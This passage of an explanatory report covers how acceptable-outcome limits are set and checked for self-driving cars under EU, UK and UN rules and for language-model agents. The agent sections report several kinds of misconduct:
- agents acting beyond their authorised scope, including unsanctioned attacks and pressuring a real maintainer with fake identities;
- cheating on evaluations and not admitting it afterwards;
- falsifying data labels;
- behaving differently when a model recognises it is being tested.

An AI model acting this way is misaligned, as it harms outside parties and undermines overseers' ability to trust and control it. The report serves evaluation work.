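*Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) adapts Q-learning, a standard method of learning from trial and error, so that the agent aims for a set level of reward. Dima and colleagues report promising preliminary experiments with learned reference policies for a single criterion, but they leave further tests of learning to future work in their corrected paper of February 2025. A learned policy would weaken the guarantee, because errors in the estimated totals could put the true average outside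 the aspiration set. An evaluator would then have to measure the outcomes on separate runs, as for any other policy.

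## Self-driving cars: acceptable outcomes set in regulation

The owner of a delivery truck can accept a 2% risk of capture because they bear most of the loss. A self-driving car also endangers pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who had no say in its software. Governments therefore decide which outcomes are acceptable, and their standards take different forms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests a numerical rate of deaths. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares the vehicle with a careful and competent human driver. A new United Nations regulation requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

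| | EU regulation | UK Act | UN regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable outcome | No more overall risk than manual driving; 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as a guide | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | No unreasonable risk; at least as good as a competent driver |
| Who sets the limit | Manufacturer, with review by an approval authority | Transport secretary, within aims set by Parliament | Manufacturer makes the case; an authority judges it |
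| Main evidence | Safety documents, scenario tests, reports from the road | Principles still in draft; companies must disclose safety data | Safety case, audits, tests, monitoring |
| Consequence of failure | Authority can refuse or withdraw approval | Transport secretary can refuse, suspend or withdraw authorisation | Authority can refuse approval |
| Status, October 2026 | In force | Passed, but not yet fully in operation | Adopted, but not yet in force |

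### A limit on deaths per hour

The EU regulation covers driverless vehicles that operate in a set area, travel a fixed route or park themselves. They must not pose an "unreasonable risk", which means a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would in comparable situations. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for its own vehicle, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the technology.

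The number appears only in a footnote, which gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as a rate that "could be considered" when a vehicle enters the market. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left the footnote unchanged.

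The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the draft regulation because it wanted public authorities, not manufacturers, to set the acceptable level of safety. The objection is serious because a lenient limit saves the manufacturer money while other people bear the extra risk. The approval authority inspects the manufacturer's criteria but has no binding figure to compare them with.

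Even a binding figure would be hard to check on the road. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, vehicles would have to run for about 30 million hours without a death (3/10⁻⁷, by the same calculation that required 149 clean runs for a 2% limit). Most vehicles under the regulation fall within a scheme that allows 1,500 registrations of each type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for ten hours a day, they would take about five and a half years to reach that total.

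The authority therefore relies on other evidence before approval. It reviews the manufacturer's hazard analysis, audits the company's safety management, and conducts or witnesses physical tests. Simulation can supplement these tests but can't replace them.

Some of the required results are exact. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, so the standard allows some collisions.

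The 2026 amendment is stricter for self-parking cars. They may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in their path. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the criteria for passing the tests. But the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user the system can detect, and the tests use an object of that size. A test with an object the size of a standing child would give little evidence of how the car would respond to a toddler who has fallen over.

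After approval, the manufacturer must immediately report any collision in which someone needs medical help, an airbag deploys or damage exceeds a threshold. Each year it must also show that the vehicle's record is consistent with the assessment made before launch. If the authority finds major breaches in the manufacturer's safety management and the manufacturer doesn't fix them at once, the authority must withdraw its safety certificate, and the vehicle can then lose its approval. No particular number of deaths or crashes triggers withdrawal.

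### A careful and competent driver

The UK Act requires that a vehicle be able to travel to "an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, but it doesn't specify a crash rate. The transport secretary uses a statement of safety principles to decide whether a vehicle meets these requirements. According to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the principles aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with the vehicles than without them.

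A vehicle can meet either aim without meeting the other. Suppose that, over a given distance, average drivers injure ten people, careful drivers injure six and an automated vehicle injures eight. Replacing average drivers with automated vehicles would make the roads safer, but the vehicles would be less safe than careful drivers. If an automated vehicle injured only five people, it would be safer than careful drivers, but total injuries would rise if cheap driverless rides more than doubled the distance people travel.

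The phrase "careful and competent" resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law, which is whether someone drove below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply this test to a single manoeuvre, but turning it into a crash rate is harder because accident statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest, and careful drivers also have crashes.

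The government consulted on a draft of the principles in June 2026. Its earlier *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* said that further consultations would allow the government to complete the secondary legislation by the second half of 2027. Companies will have to disclose safety data, and Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety* notes that those that don't can face criminal penalties.

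### A structured argument

The UN regulation comes from a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe that agrees on vehicle rules for many countries. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft Global Technical Regulation, a parallel text, relies on a "safety case" instead of a single measure of performance. A safety case is a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market, with evidence for each step.

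For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car turns safely across oncoming traffic. It could divide this into claims that the car detects approaching vehicles, estimates their speed correctly and waits for a sufficient gap. Sensor tests, simulations and road trials would support each claim. Unlike a crash rate alone, this breakdown lets an assessor see which claim lacks evidence.

However, a safety case depends on its claims being true. If it makes 50 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 61%. A false claim won't necessarily cause a crash, but the assessor has to determine which ones could. The assessor may also miss a hazard that the manufacturer left out.

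According to UN News (2026), the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must support its case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, both UN texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks. The UN regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient authority could expose people in other countries to the risk it accepted.

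The regulation was not yet in force in October 2026. UN News reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but according to a later notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months to object to the draft the UN received on 28 July. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

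### What driverless miles can establish

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The American road fatality rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, this was a strong argument against relying on road tests alone.

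Driverless fleets have since come close to that distance. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared more than 220 million miles driven without a human driver, up to March 2026, with human driving in the same five areas. It reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer crashes that deployed an airbag or caused any reported injury. The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused.

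The crash counts behind these percentages are calculated from the number of crashes the fleet is said to have avoided. Waymo's data hub lists 47 fewer serious crashes, while Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives 45. Both figures imply that about three occurred. The table uses 47, along with Alvarez's figures of 306 fewer airbag crashes and 707 fewer injury crashes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

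| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79–85% |

An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, the confidence interval for the reduction in airbag crashes ran from 76% to 98%. None of the 11 types showed a statistically significant increase.

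These results are strong evidence of fewer injuries on the roads where Waymo operates, but they don't establish whether there are fewer deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles. Cars with the same rate would have a 9% chance of causing none, so even a record of no deaths over this distance wouldn't show with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars have a lower rate. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 220 million miles take 11 million hours, just over a third of the 30 million needed to show that the cars meet the EU's stricter indicative rate.

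### Whether the benchmark is fair

Waymo itself makes the comparison, which is a reason for caution, although Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash reports. Quartz also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The cars' record is therefore weak evidence about country roads or cities with heavy snow.

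The date of the human data can also affect the comparison. One data file from Waymo (2025) has a benchmark labelled 2022, but its driverless miles run to June 2025. In 2026 the company described its comparison as covering the same period. If human crash rates had fallen by 10% since the benchmark year, a reported reduction of 82% would really be 80%. That error would make little difference here, but it would matter for a vehicle only slightly safer than human drivers.

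A larger issue is which drivers to compare the cars with. Waymo uses the average human crash rate, which includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, while the UK Act refers to careful and competent ones. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average, Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 64%. It would disappear only if their crash rate were 18% of the average or less. A fleet with a smaller reduction could pass when compared with average drivers but fail when compared with careful ones.

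The mileage also combines many versions of the software. Each update changes the policy, so a long record is good evidence that the company can produce safe versions, but weaker evidence that the latest version is safe. The EU regulation requires vehicles to record the software version at each safety event, so investigators can at least link crashes to particular versions.

### Who bears the risk

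Average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers seriously injure eight vehicle occupants and two pedestrians, while automated vehicles injure three occupants and four pedestrians. Total injuries fall from ten to seven, but those to pedestrians double.

The principle of "positive risk balance", which requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than human driving, doesn't rule this out. A German government ethics commission adopted the principle in 2017 along with other rules, including a ban on sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk. The EU regulation forbids a vehicle to give the lives of people outside it lower priority than those of its occupants, or to weigh lives by personal characteristics when some risk to life is unavoidable. But these rules concern how the car responds in an emergency. A car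 could obey them and still injure more pedestrians because its cameras detect people poorly at night.

The EU's requirements for particular scenarios offer more protection. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is no riskier than manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. However, a manufacturer that treats all pedestrian crossings as one scenario could offset more crashes at night with fewer by day. Narrower scenarios would limit such offsetting but need much more evidence. If the limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour were split equally among ten scenarios, supporting each limit from road data would take 300 million hours of driving.

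The regulation sometimes determines how risk is divided between a vehicle's passengers and other road users. When another vehicle cuts in, the rule is based on braking of no more than 2.4 metres per second squared for a driverless bus with standing passengers, compared with 6 for a vehicle whose occupants are all belted in. If the bus is travelling 60 km/h faster than the other vehicle, it must avoid a crash only when there are at least 3.63 seconds before impact, whereas the belted vehicle must avoid one with as little as 1.64 seconds. Gentler braking protects the standing passengers but puts the people in the other vehicle at some added risk. For pedestrians and cyclists, the rule uses the harder braking figure even if passengers are standing.

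Waymo's record doesn't suggest that its cars shift risk to people outside them. On its hub, Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. A shift of risk from one place to another would be harder to detect. The cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by March 2026. At the average benchmark rate across all five areas, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, with a 30% chance of having none. The data therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, let alone in one of its neighbourhoods.

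In 2024 the UK government planned to address this problem with a principle of equality and fairness. According to the road-safety group PACTS (2024), the principle was meant to ensure that automated vehicles don't make vulnerable road users worse off.

### Severe harm and new kinds of crash

A limit on deaths does not restrict injuries. A vehicle that never killed anyone could meet the EU's indicative rate even if it broke someone's leg every thousand hours. With a weighted sum of all harms, avoiding enough minor injuries could offset an extra death. Separate limits for deaths, serious injuries and minor injuries prevent this, though each limit needs its own evidence.

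A death rate is also the same whether one person dies every ten million hours or 100 people die at once every billion hours. The second pattern is possible for a fleet, because a faulty update could affect every car on the same day. Suppose a system killed 100 people at once every 100 million hours on average. Its death rate would be ten times the EU's indicative rate, yet it would have a 74% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death. The zero-failure calculation assumes that cars fail independently, but cars with a shared fault could fail together.

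Automated cars can also crash in ways that human drivers rarely do. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible. The EU regulation requires a vehicle to aim to stop after an accident and then reach a safe, stationary condition. The manoeuvre could have passed a test that checked only whether the car reached the roadside, just as the survey drone could meet its standards and still crash.

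The international standard ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian against low sunlight. Developers can reduce known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting where it operates, but they have to search for unknown ones through analysis and varied testing. The developer then argues that the remaining risk meets its acceptance criteria. This process can't prove that developers have found every new kind of crash, and the standard doesn't specify how much extra risk to a pedestrian could be justified by a lower overall death rate.

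The EU regulation requires assessors to be competent in this standard, and the search for hazards must continue after launch. If a manufacturer changes its system to deal with a significant new hazard, it must report the hazard to the authorities within a month and describe any scenario it had not anticipated.

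## Language-model agents: counting unacceptable outcomes over repeated runs

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes an action, reads the result and writes the next action. It can do whatever its tools allow, which is a wider range of actions than that of a driverless car, which can do little more than steer, accelerate and brake. An evaluator runs the agent on the same task many times and classifies what happened in each run, because nobody can list all the states the agent might reach or the probabilities of moving between them, as solving an MDP would require.

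The classification has to cover more than whether the agent completed the task. An agent asked to retrieve a file might do so by breaking into someone else's server, and a completion rate would count that run as a success.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had agents break into simulated computer networks to find protected data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the simulated networks and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

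Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This split gives the following rates.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
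| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The overall rate depends on how many runs each model had, so it doesn't describe any one agent. The intervals assume the runs were independent, but one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some of the later runs might have stayed within bounds without those messages and accounts, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

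AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity). In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, though other agents went outside the scope even when their instructions were correct. OpenAI notes in its account of the incident that the agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks, but that nobody had told them how they were allowed to use the internet.

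AISI says that, because of these conditions, it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The count of unacceptable outcomes is still valid, since the maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. It is now tightening its controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action during a run.

### A second test, in simulation

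AISI then built an evaluation in which other language models simulated the internet, so that an attack could not reach anyone. AISI again switched off the classifiers, and gave each agent a difficult security challenge that earlier attempts had supposedly failed to solve. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

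OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, gives a lower figure from AISI's testing, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The gap could come from a different version of the test or a different rule for what counted as an attack. An owner with a 2% limit would reject the agent on either figure.

When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4%. The upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.3%, so the same model would now pass a 2% limit on this task. The verdict therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards. Clearer instructions help, but only with boundaries that someone thought to include.

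GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it went ahead, even when it had identified the reply in its reasoning as probably automated. An evaluator who treated the reply as consent would count fewer breaches. AISI classed the attacks as unsanctioned, which seems right because the supposed victims had not consented and the user had no authority to consent for them.

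### Counting runs that cheat

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, summarises an agent's ability as its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

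METR calculated the horizon with three treatments of the cheating runs. To see why the treatment matters, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, completing 40 honestly, cheating on 20 and failing 40.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
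| Leave out | 50% | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 60% | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

In the example, tasks of this length are beyond the agent's horizon, exactly at it or within it, depending on the rule. METR normally counts cheating as failure. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

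Someone deciding whether to give an agent work should count cheating as failure and also report it separately, because a forbidden shortcut can do more damage than an unfinished task. A cheating run doesn't show whether the agent could have completed the task honestly, so someone worried about the agent's capabilities can't assess them by counting the run as success, even though that might seem cautious. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models.

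Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it, so assessors cannot rely on asking agents whether they cheated.

### Grading severity

A single count of breaches gives a careless remark the same weight as a deleted database, so OpenAI graded misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce a new final turn with simulated tools. An automated monitor then graded these new turns. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without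 asking.

GPT-6 Astra had 34 flags at level 3 or above, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73, or about one in 740. Neither had any at level 4. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, an organisation that ran a million similar tasks could expect about 630 flags at level 3 or above. Flags at levels 1 and 2 were far more common, occurring in 13.6% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so an owner's verdict would depend heavily on whether they drew the line at level 1 or level 3.

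The monitor based its judgements on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing a larger share of unacceptable actions. This is less likely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI says a monitor can usually recognise without seeing the reasoning.

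Combining different types of harm into one rate can also hide a failure. In another set of tests, OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace software, with and without a policy that told them when to ask the user for confirmation. With the policy, GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks was 4.5% with the policy and 4.3% without it. The overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and a company with a strict limit on leaks would have learned little from that figure.

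### A release withheld

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The Italian news report *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, from Punto Informatico, links the decision to the concern that existing safeguards may not be enough for future models.

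OpenAI can't have required zero breaches in every test, because it had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September even though the system card described AISI's simulated attacks. The public version included the safeguards that AISI had switched off, so OpenAI was judging a different combination of model and protections from the one AISI tested.

A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on general release in November. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI added stricter safeguards against higher-risk cybersecurity requests. These safeguards restrict what users can obtain from the model, so they are not evidence that it stays within its scope on a legitimate task.

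### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some outcomes may be too rare to appear in a test of any practical size, yet still occur once millions of people use a model. If an outcome never appears in the test runs, that alone gives only an upper bound on its rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test prompt by measuring how close it comes to producing the unwanted behaviour.

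For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model will respond with that behaviour. The highest p in a set of prompts tends to rise with the size of the set, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually dangerous prompt. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the test data and extend it to predict the highest p in a much larger set.

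Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest p is 0.001 and the tenth highest is 0.00001. Their −log p values are 6.91 and 11.51, so going from the top 1 in 100 prompts to the top 1 in 1,000 multiplies −log p by 0.6. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies it by 0.6 again.

| Number of prompts | −log p for the worst prompt | Probability of the behaviour |
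|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 4.14 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.49 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.49 | 22% |

The method predicts that a million prompts would include one that produces the behaviour more than a fifth of the time, even though the worst prompt in the test would almost never produce it.

Jones and colleagues report that they could forecast the emergence of several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecasts depend on the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the data and that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Deliberately searching for a prompt that makes the model misbehave violates the second assumption. The evaluator must also know which behaviour to look for.

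The method is harder to apply to long agent tasks. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, an evaluator can calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. For a sequence of actions and results, the evaluator usually has to repeat the whole run, and estimating a p of 0.001 takes thousands of runs of each task. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median cost for solving one of AISI's hardest challenges was $429. At that price, 1,000 runs of one task would cost $429,000.

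### Whether agents can predict their own success

An agent that could predict which tasks it would fail could decline them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances of success before starting tasks and while working through multi-step tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through the multi-step tasks.

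The models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. The Gemini-based agents mentioned earlier estimated their chance of success at 77% on average, so they would expect to gain 0.54 points per task. At their true success rate of 22%, they would lose an average of 0.56. After failures, some of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested became less overconfident and made better decisions, but others did not.

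In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, the study of those Gemini-based agents, estimates made before the attempt tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work produced the best-calibrated estimates.

An owner could still use such estimates to rank tasks, and use the results of past runs to set the cut-off. Guyer and Dietterich's rank-based correction does something similar for forecasts of a fixed policy. But both studies of language models tested predictions of task completion, and a model that correctly predicts success may succeed by acting outside its scope. Both studies also predate GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may predict their success more accurately.

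### Whether a test represents use

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol. Both findings can be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. The table includes one of OpenAI's tests, in which a model working on very hard or impossible security problems could get the answer by attacking a planted service outside its task. It also includes a test by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models.

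| Test | Outcome counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: planted service | Attack on the service | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: simulated internet | Completed attack outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: workplace software, with confirmation policy | Any misaligned outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI: past coding tasks | Flag at level 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo: simulated research task | Falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |

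OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and OpenAI used the planted service to test whether the effect carried over. It carried over to that setting, but not reliably to AISI's. An owner should therefore give most weight to the test that most resembles the intended work, and repeat it with the tools and safeguards the agent will have.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In the past coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI excluded every case where either model showed this awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, the rate of awareness reached 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against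 the model's alignment.

Recognising a test could make a model more careful because it is being watched, or less careful because the situation doesn't seem real. AISI doesn't know how much this affected its results. If GPT-6 Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as simulated, the 29.2% rate overstates the danger in ordinary use.

But a model can be wrong about what is simulated. Anthropic describes four incidents in which evaluators told its Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. That suggests such incidents are rare, though many of the transcripts may have contained no comparable opportunity to cause harm.

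AISI's most recent published test, from December 2026, gave models the goal of taking over a well-defended simulated company network, so it measured ability rather than restraint. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier way in than AISI had intended. Some of those successes might count as cheating under METR's definition.

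AISI had asked for the attacks, so the test does not measure how often either model would attack something without permission. The results are still relevant to how often an owner can accept such attacks. A limit of one out-of-scope attempt in 1,000 may be tolerable for an agent that can't get past ordinary defences, but it is too lenient for one that usually can.
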